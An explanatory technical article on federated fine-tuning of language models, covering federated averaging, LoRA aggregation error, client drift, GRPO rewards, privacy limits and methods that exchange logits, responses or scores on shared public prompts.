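# Using a shared public dataset to stabilise privacy-preserving fine-tuning of language models across separate data holders

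## Training one language model on data that clients keep private

Federated fine-tuning lets several organisations adapt one language model to their combined data while each keeps its own data on its own machines. Fine-tuning means further training of a model that has already learned general language from a large body of text. Each organisation, called a client, trains a copy of the model and sends the results to a coordinator, called the server, which combines them and sends the combination back.

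Suppose four hospitals want a model that reasons well about diagnoses. They treat different kinds of patient and may not share their records, but all of them can use a public collection of medical exam questions with answers. *PubSwap* (Nayak, Askin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a small version of this case. Each of four simulated clients received 3,956 medical exam questions to treat as private. Another 1,977 formed a public set that every client could use, and a further 1,977 were used for testing. The experiment used no patient records, so it is much less relevant to the handling of real clinical text than to the training procedure.

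The hospitals could take a simpler approach by pooling their records, which privacy law often forbids, or by each training a model alone. However, *A Survey on Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) cites a shortfall of up to 7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, when models are trained alone rather than federatedly.

### One round of federated averaging

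Training proceeds in rounds. For language models, Yan, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, describe a round that runs as follows:

1. The server sends every client the current values of the trainable parameters.
2. Each client trains on its private data for a number of steps. These are local steps, and τ stands for their number per round.
3. Each client uploads its new parameter values.
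4. The server averages the uploads, and the average opens the next round.

The averaging rule comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who named the method federated averaging. If client k holds nₖ of the n training examples and ends the round with parameters wₖ, the new shared model is

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

If every client takes one local step per round, using all its data, a round of federated averaging is the same as one step of ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. Increasing the number of local steps, τ, requires more computation per round but less communication overall. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a version that synchronised at every step.

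Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not always produce a good model. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 examples and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but it did better on the full training set than either network alone when they had started from the same values. Federated fine-tuning meets this condition because all clients begin from the same pretrained model and return to one shared model at each round.

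### LoRA adapters and the error in averaging them

A language model has billions of parameters, and sending all of them every round is expensive. Most federated fine-tuning therefore relies on low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a product of two thin trainable matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

For an m × d matrix W₀, B is m × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is small. B and A together form a LoRA adapter. Nayak and colleagues used rank 32. At that rank, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 262,144 entries, 64 times fewer than the matrix's roughly 16.8 million. For the whole of GPT-3, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters.

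The saving introduces an error. Client i learns the change BᵢAᵢ, so the server should average these products. The scheme with the lowest overhead instead averages the B matrices and the A matrices separately, then multiplies the two averages. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) shows that the result contains each client's own product plus every cross term BᵢAⱼ, which pairs one client's B with another client's A, although no client trained the two together. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) calls these cross terms chimeric. Averaging full weight matrices does not produce them.

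For two clients the algebra is short. The correct average minus the separately averaged version equals

(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) / 4

If the matrices are single numbers, with B₁ = A₁ = 1 and B₂ = A₂ = −1, both clients have learned the same change, 1, but averaging A and B separately gives 0. Real clients start each round from a common pair and would rarely end up so far apart. In the formula, the error is zero if the clients have the same A or the same B, and it grows with the product of their differences in the two matrices. *CFLoRA* (2026) adds that the error compounds over successive rounds and slows convergence.

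The server can instead average the products, which takes more work. The average of N products of rank r can have rank up to Nr, so an adapter of the original size generally can't reproduce it exactly. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) describes a medical system that averages the products, then keeps only the r largest components. On average these retained 94.6% of the update's singular-value energy, a measure of how much of a matrix its largest components account for. To keep messages small, Nayak and colleagues averaged the factors separately and accepted the resulting error. Their plain federated baseline still raised accuracy on the medical questions from 49.2% to 58.7% in its best setting, so the error is tolerable in at least some cases.

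### Client drift

The disagreement in that formula is called client drift, the growing difference between clients' models as each trains on its own data. Heterogeneity, the degree to which the clients' private data differ, causes this drift. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) explain in *SCAFFOLD* that each client's model moves towards the parameters that are best for its own data, so the server's average moves towards the mean of those separate optima. That mean is generally not the best model for all the clients' data combined.

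A model with a single parameter x illustrates this. Client 1 has the loss x²/2, which is lowest at 0, and client 2 has the much steeper loss 9(x − 10)²/2, which is lowest at 10. The average of the two losses is lowest at x = 9. Federated averaging converges to 9 with one local step per round, but to about 6.1 with ten local steps of size 0.1. As the number of local steps τ grows, the result approaches 5, halfway between the two clients' optima. More rounds do not help, because the procedure has already converged to the wrong value. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that drift persists even without noise, when every client takes part and computes exact gradients. Smaller steps reduce the drift but slow training.

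For two clients that train a language model on private data, Nayak and colleagues derive a bound in a simplified setting. Write Δₜ for the distance between the clients' parameters after t local steps, η for the step size, L for a constant that limits how fast gradients change with the parameters, and ζ for the difference between the two clients' average gradients at the same parameters. Then

Δₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 + ηL) · Δₜ + ηζ + noise

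Heterogeneous data can add as much as ηζ to the gap at every step, and the first factor can magnify any existing gap. This is an upper limit, so actual drift may be well below it.

The choice of τ is therefore a compromise. A run of 360 local steps needs 36 synchronisations at τ = 10 and only three at τ = 120. The effect on accuracy varies more than the theory might suggest. In Nayak and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of plain federated training on the medical questions fell from 58.7% at τ = 10 to 56.0% at τ = 120, although the latter run was slightly longer. On hard mathematics problems, the accuracy of a model with four billion parameters rose from 66.9% to 67.4% over the same range. An older experiment on images also found little loss. In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) gave each of ten clients pictures of only one kind of object. Five passes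 over the local data between synchronisations did about as well as one (44.4% against 43.9%), though both results were poor. One possible explanation that Nayak and colleagues offer for their own results is that each synchronisation reset the optimiser, the part of the training software that keeps a record of recent gradients, so very frequent synchronisation also reduced accuracy.

### Learning from checked answers

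The medical experiment used reinforcement learning, in which the model samples complete answers, called responses, and training makes the better ones more probable. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a score, called a verifiable reward, of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In reinforcement learning, the model is usually called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

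A reward of 1 means little until one knows how hard the question was. Earlier methods trained a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic and compares each response with others to the same prompt. For a group with rewards r₁, …, r_K, the advantage of response k is

Aₖ = (rₖ − r̄) / σ

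where r̄ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more probable and a negative one makes it less so. GRPO also limits how much one batch of responses can move the policy. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio between the new and old probabilities of a token (a word or piece of a word), and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a band, 0.8 to 1.25 in Nayak and colleagues' runs.

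If one of eight responses is correct, the mean is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when computing the variance gives about 2.47 and −0.35.) A rare success therefore gets a large weight. If four responses were correct and four wrong, the advantages would be +1 and −1.

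If all eight are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt gives no gradient from the reward. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes. Some versions of GRPO also penalise moving away from a reference model. This penalty can still produce a small gradient, but that gradient carries no information about the answer.

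Groups in which all eight responses are wrong are common on hard prompts. A model that solves a question one time in ten will produce such a group with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. At one time in fifty, the probability is 85%. If a hospital's records never cover some disease, its model may have a success rate this low on every question about it, while another hospital's model answers the same questions easily.

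Advantages are also hard to compare between clients. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *FGRPO* that each client normalises rewards within its own groups, so a modest gain on easy questions can produce gradients as large as those from real progress on hard ones. They therefore give more weight in the average to clients that have improved on their own recent record. In general, clients that never see the same prompts have little basis for comparison.

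### What keeping data local protects

Papers in this field often call federated training "privacy-preserving", and usually they mean only that the raw data do not move. Differential privacy is a much stronger property, and a mathematical one. Let M be a randomised training procedure, and let its output be everything that an observer can see, including any messages that the observer receives. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and for every set S of possible outputs,

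Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε is small, one patient's record hardly changes what the observer is likely to see. At ε = 0.1, no outcome becomes more than about 1.11 times as probable, apart from the allowance δ, which should be tiny. Training procedures usually provide this guarantee by limiting each record's influence and adding random noise of a calculated size, which tends to reduce the model's accuracy.

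Keeping data local does not by itself provide differential privacy. The uploads depend on the records, and plain federated averaging neither limits that dependence nor adds noise to hide it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose inputs are word counts, where the non-zero entries of a client's gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. They expect large networks to be harder to attack, but still vulnerable. Uploading an adapter instead of the full model reduces the size of the upload but does not solve this problem. A hospital that needs differential privacy has to add a mechanism that provides it and state ε, δ and what counts as one record.

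### How public data came into federated training

Much early work on drift changed the training algorithm. For example, Karimireddy and colleagues correct each local step using an estimate of how far the client's direction departs from the common one. Zhao and colleagues changed the data instead. In their extreme case, where each of ten clients held images of a single class, federated averaging reached about 44% accuracy, compared with about 81% when the classes were spread evenly. When they added a balanced set one-tenth the size of the clients' combined data to every client's training data, accuracy rose to 74%.

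The ten clients held 40,000 images in total, and the shared set had 4,000. That is a tenth of the total but as many images as each client owned, so half of what every client trained on was common to all. The public set in the medical experiment is about half the size of one client's private data, and an eighth of the total. Comparing such figures requires knowing whether the researchers measured the shared set against one client's data or against the total.

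A second line of work began as an attempt to reduce how much data clients send. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, and *Communication-Efficient On-Device Machine Learning* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a federated version in which clients exchange outputs instead of parameters. Imitation requires both models' outputs on the same example, but clients do not share private examples, so each client averaged its outputs over all its private examples with the same label. A client then uploaded 100 numbers per round instead of about 1.2 million parameters, but with ten devices accuracy was 75%, compared with 91% for parameter averaging. Later papers, including Nayak and colleagues', cite this work alongside methods that use public data, although it used none.

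In *FedMD* (Li and Wang, 2019), clients share a labelled public dataset. Each client trains first on this dataset and then on its own private data. In each later round, every client computes class scores on a sample of the public examples, and the server averages them. Each client then trains its model to match the average and trains again on its private data. The clients' models can have different architectures. In a test with ten different networks, this method improved test accuracy by an average of 20% over training without collaboration.

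Lin, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning*, moved the imitation to the server and removed the need for labels. Clients train only on their private data and upload their models. The server averages these models, then trains the average to match the clients' combined outputs on unlabelled examples, which may come from another domain. In one image task where the clients' data differed greatly, this method reached 75% accuracy in about 39 rounds, compared with about 325 for federated averaging. Longer local training helped because it made the clients' models more varied, which improved their combined outputs. Methods that exchange outputs can therefore make use of drift, which partly reflects what clients have learned separately. Lin and colleagues also warn that uploaded models may leak memorised data, and they leave protections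 such as differential privacy to be added.

These methods use a public dataset in two ways. Zhao and colleagues use it as shared training data, which makes the clients' local objectives more alike. Lin and colleagues use it as a common set of inputs for comparing models and transferring what they have learned, and the clients themselves never train on it. Li and Wang use their public set in both ways. Both uses are also possible with language models, since clients can train on shared prompts and can also exchange their models' outputs for those prompts, either as logits (the model's raw scores for every possible next token) or as whole responses. PubSwap, the method that Nayak and colleagues tested on the medical questions, combines both uses in a single training step, so a gain over plain federated averaging does not show which use produced it.

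## What clients can exchange on public prompts

A public prompt gives every client's model the same input, so the server can compare and combine their outputs. For each prompt, a client can send logits, a whole response, or a score for a response that another model wrote. These messages differ greatly in size. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its logits for a single token position take about 201 kilobytes at 32-bit precision. A response of 128 tokens takes about 256 bytes if the client sends each token as a two-byte number, and a score takes a few bytes.

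The smaller messages also carry less information. Suppose the prompt is an exam question about a patient with chest pain. One hospital's logits might show that its model gives "embolism" a probability of 0.5 and "pneumonia" 0.4. Its response would contain the reasoning and a single diagnosis, with no sign of how close the choice was. Its score would show only how well another model's answer did in the hospital's check.

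### Logits

The exchange of class scores in Li and Wang's FedMD also works for language models, because a language model is in effect a classifier with one class per token. *Federated Language Models Under Bandwidth Budgets* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) presents a version called Federated Probe-Logit Distillation (FPLD), whose public set consists of texts without answers. In each round, every client fine-tunes the current shared model on its private data, runs it on each public text, and uploads the logits for the single token that would follow. The server averages the clients' logits for each text and converts the average into probabilities, which serve as the teacher. It then trains a student model to reproduce these probabilities and sends that model to the clients for the next round.

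With m public texts x₁, …, x_m, the server minimises

(1/m) Σₗ KL(teacher(xₗ) ‖ student(xₗ))

The KL divergence is the extra prediction loss from using the student's probabilities when the teacher's are correct. It is zero only if the two agree.

The size of a client's logit upload depends on the vocabulary size and the number of prompts, not on the size of the model. For GPT-2 and 2,048 prompts, sending 32-bit logits for one token position per prompt takes 2,048 × 50,257 × 4 bytes, or 393 MiB per client per round. This is only slightly smaller than GPT-2's own parameters, which take 475 MiB, but the saving would be greater for a larger model with the same vocabulary. If each prompt were 128 tokens long, sending logits for every position would take about 49 GiB.

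### Compressing the logits

Rounding each logit to 8 bits cuts the upload to 98 MiB, but the obvious way of rounding left the model much worse than it was before training. Dubey and Huo tested a scheme that divides the range from −40 to 40 into 256 equal bins and sends the number of the bin. In the first round, more than half of GPT-2's raw logits lay outside that range, and the scheme moved all of them to its edge. The student's perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about held-out text, was 145 after that round, compared with 59 for the pretrained model and 40.5 when clients sent full-precision logits. A perplexity of 40 corresponds to a choice among 40 equally likely tokens.

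Two changes fix this without using more bits. The first is for each client to centre its logits before rounding, by subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest. Almost all the values then fit into the range. Subtracting the same constant from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the client doesn't need to send the midpoint to the server.

The other change is dither, a random offset that keeps the clients' rounding errors from all having the same sign. Suppose the rounding grid has a spacing of 1, and four clients all have the logit 0.3. Ordinary rounding gives 0 for each client, so the average is also 0. With dither, each client adds an offset between −0.5 and 0.5 before rounding. The server generates the same offsets from a shared seed and subtracts them afterwards. If the offsets are 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the clients send 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the server recovers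 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.7. The average is 0.35, which is much closer to the true value of 0.3.

Dubey and Huo prove a bound on the remaining damage. Let the range run from −L to L, with b bits per logit and K clients. If all centred logits fit into the range, the expected KL divergence between the teacher before and after compression is at most

L² / (6K(2ᵇ − 1)²)

For L = 40 and four clients, the bound is about 0.001 at 8 bits and 0.30 at 4 bits. Doubling the number of clients halves it, and it does not depend on vocabulary size, so a designer can choose the number of bits in advance. However, the bound applies only to the teacher. A further guarantee for the student assumes a much simpler model than a fine-tuned neural network, so the evidence for GPT-2 is experimental.

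The evidence that 8-bit logits work about as well as 32-bit logits is fairly good. Over ten repetitions, final perplexity was 0.23 lower with 8 bits than with 32, with a 95% interval from 0.79 lower to 0.33 higher. Four bits also showed no detectable loss by the final round, although they did slightly worse in the first. Two bits were too few and gave a perplexity of 65.9. A separate test removed centring and dither in turn. At 8 bits, removing dither hardly changed perplexity (44.2 against 44.0), while removing centring raised it to 54.8. At 2 bits, centred logits without dither gave a perplexity of 6,324.

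Clients may also have unequal connections. A follow-up, Dubey and Huo's *Matching Rates and Optimal Allocation for Federated Probe-Logit Distillation* (2026), optimises how a fixed total of bits is divided among clients. Where the optimised division differed from an equal one, it lowered the KL divergence by about 3% to 6.5%, a modest gain for the extra complexity.

### Logits compared with averaged parameters

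Logit exchange can be inaccurate even when it compresses well. Dubey and Huo compared FPLD with several kinds of parameter averaging on the same data. Each of the four simulated clients held 4,000 sequences of 128 tokens from Wikipedia articles. The table shows total uploads over five rounds and final perplexity, averaged over three repetitions.

| What clients send | Total uploads | Final perplexity |
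|---|---|---|
| All parameters, 32 bits | 9.27 GiB | 30.8 |
| LoRA adapters of rank 8, 32 bits | 22.5 MiB | 32.2 |
| Logits, 32 bits | 7.67 GiB | 43.6 |
| Logits, 8 bits | 1.92 GiB | 44.2 |
| Logits, 4 bits | 0.96 GiB | 43.3 |

The adapter figure comes from the better of two learning rates; the other gave 34.9. With either rate, averaging adapters took about 87 times less upload than 8-bit logits and produced a clearly better model. Compression cannot explain the difference, since uncompressed logits did no better. A more likely cause is that each client trains on about 512,000 token positions per round, but the student learns about the result from only 2,048 next-token predictions. Part of the gap also comes from the training schedule, under which FPLD peaked after one or two rounds and then got worse. Even at its best round, it trailed full parameter averaging by 10.0.

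The upload figures also overstate FPLD's savings, because the server sends the whole student back to every client. This adds 9.27 GiB of downloads over the run, the same as in full parameter averaging. Using 8-bit logits therefore cuts uploads by 79% but total traffic by about 40%.

The case for exchanging logits is therefore strongest when the clients' parameters cannot be averaged. Dubey and Huo combined two GPT-2 clients with two GPT-Neo clients, whose networks have a different structure but the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The server kept a GPT-2 student and sent back its predictions on the public texts instead of parameters. With 8-bit logits, the student reached a perplexity of 47.7, only slightly above the 45.5 reached when all four clients used GPT-2 under the same procedure. The clients must share a tokenizer because the server averages the logit at position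 1,000 of one client's list with the logit at position 1,000 of another's, and both must refer to the same token. Dubey and Huo recommend exchanging parameters or adapters when all clients share an architecture.

### Sending only part of the prediction

Most of the 50,257 logits belong to tokens that have almost no chance of coming next. In distillation without federation, *Vector-Quantized Soft Label Compression for Dataset Distillation* (2026) keeps only the teacher's 20 largest logits and compresses those further. This matched or outperformed distillation with all the logits. With two bytes for each token number and two for its value, 20 logits take 80 bytes instead of 201 kilobytes. However, Dubey and Huo cite a proof that keeping only the largest probabilities gives the student a biased estimate of the teacher's distribution. In a federation, the clients' lists would also contain different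 tokens, so the server would need a rule for the missing entries.

*TallyTrain* (Achanta and Reed, 2026) has each client send only the index of its most probable class or token, which takes two bytes for a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's. Every client then trains towards the share of votes that each class or token received. On a language task with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, votes did as well as full probabilities with up to 4,096 times less communication.

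On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, votes gave 33.2% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for full probabilities. Achanta and Reed attribute this to the clients' models being poorly trained. Such models spread their probability over many classes, and so does their average, whereas ten votes can fall on at most ten classes.

Their table also includes a control that most papers in this area lack, in which clients trained on the same public images with the correct labels and exchanged nothing. These clients reached 32.0%. Exchanging full probabilities gave no improvement over this control, and exchanging votes added about one percentage point. If the only comparison had been with clients that lacked the public images, readers could easily have mistaken the benefit of the labels for a benefit of the exchange. Achanta and Reed also find that exchanging outputs alone levels off at a lower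 accuracy than parameter averaging, and they recommend adding an occasional round of averaging where accuracy matters most.

### Which clients to trust

Averaging predictions can favour a wrong answer when clients know different things. Suppose only one of four hospitals has treated a certain disease. Its model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and a common wrong one 0.04, while the other three models each give them 0.1 and 0.6. The averages are 0.30 for the correct diagnosis and 0.46 for the wrong one, so the student learns the wrong one. Voting would also select the wrong diagnosis, by three votes to one.

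Kovalchuk, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Who to Trust?*, analyse this problem for classifiers. If the server gives client i the weight wᵢ, the mean squared error of the combined prediction is at most

B² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)χ), where χ = Σᵢ wᵢ²

Here B bounds the systematic error that remains after weighting, σ² bounds the variance of the clients' errors and ρ their correlation. Equal weights minimise χ, so they are the best choice against random errors, but they don't correct the systematic errors of clients that have never seen a topic. Moving weight to the clients that know the topic reduces B but raises χ, so it helps only if the clients really differ. Kovalchuk and colleagues weight each client by how familiar an example is to its model, which they estimate from the client's outputs. Consistent with this analysis, their weighting helped most when the clients' data were very different, and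 otherwise did about as well as plain averaging.

In *Adaptive Federated Distillation for Multi-Domain Non-IID Textual Data*, Xiao and Liu (2025) gave each of five clients Amazon reviews of one product type and set the weights from the clients' training losses. For sentiment classification over all product types, the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) rose from 79.1 with equal weights to 82.0. Weights based on the amount of data reached at most 80.8. On health products, however, the score fell from 77.1 to 74.7. A single set of weights for all prompts can't fully solve the problem of the four hospitals, because the specialist hospital may differ from one question to the next.

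### Whole responses

A client that sends text does not need the same tokenizer as the others. Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, build a complete training method on this, called FedCoFiT. The clients never exchange parameters, and each keeps its own model throughout. The public set contains prompts without answers. One round runs as follows:

1. Each client trains its model on its private data.
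2. It samples one response to every public prompt and uploads the texts.
3. The server runs each response through a sentence encoder, a small network that turns a text into a list of numbers, its embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The server scales every embedding to length 1.
4. For each prompt, the server groups the clients' responses into clusters of similar meaning and sets isolated responses aside. It keeps the largest cluster. If every response is isolated, it keeps them all.
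5. It computes the centre of that cluster and picks the response nearest to it. This response becomes the pseudo-label, the text that all clients will treat as the correct answer.
6. The server sends the pseudo-labels to the clients. Each client trains on them together with its private data, giving the two sources equal weight in the loss.

If two clusters are equally large, the server takes the tighter one. Because the server chooses an existing response in step 5, it doesn't have to write a new one that represents the whole cluster, which there is no obvious way to do. Most of the generated text therefore goes unused. With ten clients and 500 prompts, the clients write 5,000 responses per round and the server keeps 500.

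Abourayya and colleagues tested the selection rule separately, with TinyLlama (a model of about one billion parameters) as every client's model. They trained on Dolly-15K, a set of 15,000 instructions with responses, and measured performance on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions. The full rule scored 51.10, compared with 50.06 for picking a random response from the largest cluster and 48.17 for ignoring the clusters and picking the response with the smallest average distance to all the others. Most of the benefit seems to come from finding the majority first. Without that step, the chosen response may lie between two incompatible answers, or one bad response may have shifted the choice.

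Responses in the same cluster agree, but they may all be wrong. In the example of the four hospitals, the three that share a mistake would form the largest cluster, and the server would discard the only good answer. Raising the specialist's confidence would not help, because a sampled response contains no probabilities. When the public prompts come with known answers, the server can check responses against those answers instead of relying on clusters, which makes exchange during reinforcement learning attractive.

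### What the FedCoFiT scores leave open

Abourayya and colleagues compared FedCoFiT with three ways of combining LoRA adapters. FedIT averages the two adapter matrices separately, which introduces the cross terms described earlier. FLoRA stacks the clients' matrices, which avoids these terms but makes the messages larger. FlexLoRA combines the products of each client's two matrices, then splits the result into new adapters. The table shows IFEval scores after training on Dolly-15K, with training on the pooled data for reference.

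| Method | TinyLlama | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 49.32 | 54.18 | 58.71 |
| FedIT | 43.82 | 50.37 | 52.38 |
| FLoRA | 50.26 | 53.29 | 58.49 |
| FlexLoRA | 50.73 | 52.61 | 57.24 |
| FedCoFiT | 51.19 | 54.36 | 57.96 |

The full comparison covers 18 settings, with three models each trained on six datasets and tested for instruction following, knowledge or chat quality. FedCoFiT beat FedIT in all 18. It beat all the adapter methods in nine settings and lost to the best of them, FLoRA, in the other nine. Most of these margins are small. On the TinyLlama test in the table, FedCoFiT led FLoRA by 0.93 points, but changing only the sentence encoder moved FedCoFiT's score between 51.12 and 52.47. TinyLlama's MMLU results are little help in comparing the methods, since they all lie between 21 and 23, below the 25 expected from random guessing on a four-option test. Overall,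 FedCoFiT seems to have performed about as well as FLoRA with a tiny fraction of the communication.

None of these comparisons includes clients that train only on their own data, so it is unclear how much the exchange contributed. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that the gap between training alone and exchanging can be large, but it may be smaller here for two reasons. In each experiment, all clients drew their private data from the same dataset, so each client's own data may already have covered most of what it could learn from the others. FedCoFiT also beat training on the pooled data, which is usually treated as an upper limit, in 15 of the 18 settings. If more data did not help there, a client with a tenth of the data might have scored nearly as well.

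Two extra runs would resolve most of this uncertainty. In the first, each client would train only on its private data, for the same number of steps. In the second, each client would also train on its own responses to the public prompts, without seeing other clients' responses. The difference between the second run and FedCoFiT would measure the value of the exchange, because both involve the same amount of training on public prompts.

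FedCoFiT has a clearer advantage when clients' adapters differ in rank. With TinyLlama adapters of rank 8, 16 and 32 spread over ten clients, FedIT could not run, and FedCoFiT scored higher than FLoRA and FlexLoRA on all six datasets. Every client in this test used the same base model. The method should also work with different base models, since clients exchange only text, but the reported scores do not cover that case.

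### How much communication responses save

Abourayya and colleagues illustrate the saving with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Ten clients each answer 1,024 prompts with 128 tokens, at two bytes per token, and receive one pseudo-label per prompt in return. Counting both directions, the total is

2 × 10 × 1,024 × 128 × 2 = 5,242,880 bytes

This is exactly 5.0 MiB (the paper gives 5.2, which is the value in megabytes). In the paper's calculation, a rank-32 adapter on two of the attention matrices in each of the model's 126 layers is 504 MiB, or 1,008 MiB for an upload and a download. The paper gives this as about 194 times as much communication. With adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices, the figure is 5,229 MiB and the stated ratio is 1,006.

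The two sides of this comparison count different things. The factor of 10 in the first calculation stands for the ten clients, but the adapter sizes are for a single client. The corrected comparison is:

| | One client | Ten clients | Ratio to responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses and pseudo-labels | 0.5 MiB | 5 MiB | 1 |
| Adapter on two attention matrices | 1,008 MiB | 10,080 MiB | about 2,000 |
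| Adapter on all attention and feed-forward matrices | 5,229 MiB | 52,290 MiB | about 10,500 |

The slip therefore understates the advantage of responses by a factor of ten, but it affects only this worked example. The communication totals reported with the experimental scores are summed over all clients. For LLaMA-7B on Dolly-15K, FedCoFiT used 0.006 GB, compared with 3.13 GB for FedIT and 20.63 GB for FLoRA.

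Some of the example's assumptions may understate the size of responses. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 tokens, and clients with different tokenizers have to send plain text, which takes roughly four bytes per token in English and would halve the ratios. Reasoning models also write far more than 128 tokens. At 4,000 tokens per response and four bytes per token, the ten clients would exchange about 313 MiB, and the smaller adapter would need about 32 times as much. Responses would still take much less data than adapters for a model of this size, but the ratio may not be in the thousands. For a small model the difference could disappear, because the rank-8 GPT-2 adapters in Dubey and Huo's experiment took only 1.1 MiB per upload.

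### Scores

Clients can also rate answers instead of writing them. *FedGRPO* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses these ratings to train one large model that the server owns. The clients do not train that model or receive a copy of it. They use their private data, and the smaller models they have trained on those data, only to judge its answers.

The server has many questions without answers and 100 auxiliary questions with answers. For each unanswered question, it finds the 20 most similar auxiliary questions and has every client's model answer them. The two clients with the highest accuracy become the experts for that question. The server then samples eight candidate responses from its own model and sends them to the experts. If an expert's private data contains the question with a trusted answer, the expert returns 1 for a correct candidate and 0 for a wrong one. Otherwise, it returns the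 score from its own reward model, a model trained to judge responses. The server uses the scores to update its model with GRPO.

Choosing experts separately for each question addresses the problem of the four hospitals. The hospital that has treated a disease should do best on similar questions, and the others then have no influence on the answer. This works only if the auxiliary set contains such questions, which is doubtful for rare diseases when the set has only 100 questions. In a test with eight clients, two experts per question worked best.

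The formula in the paper needs care. For one candidate response with scores rₖ from the experts, it defines the reward as

Rₖ = (rₖ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the experts' scores and ε is a small constant. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero. If the experts return 1 and 0, the rewards are +1 and −1, and their effects on the model cancel. If both return 1, both rewards are zero, although the answer is probably right. Taken literally, the formula measures disagreement among experts and gives a response no net update when the server sums over them. Zhu and colleagues remark that their symbol for one response may stand for several, so the code they ran may have compared candidates with each other. An implementation should combine the experts' scores for each candidate first, then standardise over the eight candidates, as GRPO normally does.

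Combining scores requires a common scale. If one client's reward model produced values between 0 and 1 and another's between −10 and 10, the second would almost entirely determine the combined score. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), which applies score exchange to models that process images and text, has each client subtract the average score on its own training data and divide by the standard deviation of those scores. The average and standard deviation do not depend on other clients' scores, so a response that every client rates highly keeps its high rating.

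Zhu and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested them on six problem sets. In the main experiment, some clients held the answers to the server's questions. A model with seven billion parameters reached an average accuracy of 36.9%, compared with 37.0% for GRPO on pooled data and 19.9% before training. The small gap between the two methods is not very surprising, because an expert that checks a response against the known answer returns the same reward that centralised training would compute. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether the server finds suitable experts. It also depends on the server having obtained questions whose answers lie in the clients' private data.

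The harder experiment removed the known answers, so all scores came from the clients' reward models. The same model then reached 32.7%. Two smaller models fell less far below centralised training, scoring 31.0% against 32.3% and 14.6% against 16.8%. The reward models had 1.5 billion parameters and still provided a useful signal, despite being much smaller than the model they scored.

The comparison with other federated methods is weaker evidence. The best of them reached 32.1% with the largest model when answers were available, but one that combined adapters with GRPO ended at 18.6%, below the untrained model, possibly because its settings were poor.

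Zhu and colleagues report 2.4 MB of communication for a full training run, compared with 6.1 GB for exchanging adapters of the largest model. The 2.4 MB covers only the scores, but the server also has to send the experts the candidates, each of which can be up to 2,048 tokens long. At two bytes per token, sending them for a single pass over 2,000 questions, with eight candidates and two experts per question, could take up to 131 MB. That is still about 47 times less than the adapters, but most of the traffic is now text sent from the server to the clients.

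Scores can only rate what the server's model has written, and more bandwidth cannot change that. On a question that this model almost never solves, all eight candidates will usually be wrong, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from. An expert whose model can solve the question can't convey the solution through a score, though a response from that model could contain it.

### Choosing a message

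When all clients can train the same adapter, averaging adapters is the natural starting point. In Dubey and Huo's tests, averaging was more accurate than exchanging logits and used fewer resources. Messages about public prompts should then be judged by what they add to averaging. Nayak and colleagues' PubSwap follows this approach, averaging adapters between rounds and exchanging responses between those averaging steps. When averaging is impossible or takes too many resources, the choice of what to exchange depends mainly on what the clients' models have in common and on who is supposed to get a better model.

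| | Logits | Whole responses | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload per prompt | 201 kB per token position for GPT-2 at 32 bits, 50 kB at 8 bits | 2 to 4 bytes per token | A few bytes per candidate, plus the candidates' text in the other direction |
| What clients need | The same tokenizer and access to the logits | A model that can write responses and that they can fine-tune | Known answers or a reliable reward model |
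| What is lost | Everything after the next token, unless clients send more positions | The probabilities of other answers, and minority answers if the server keeps only the majority's | Any solution that the trained model does not produce itself |
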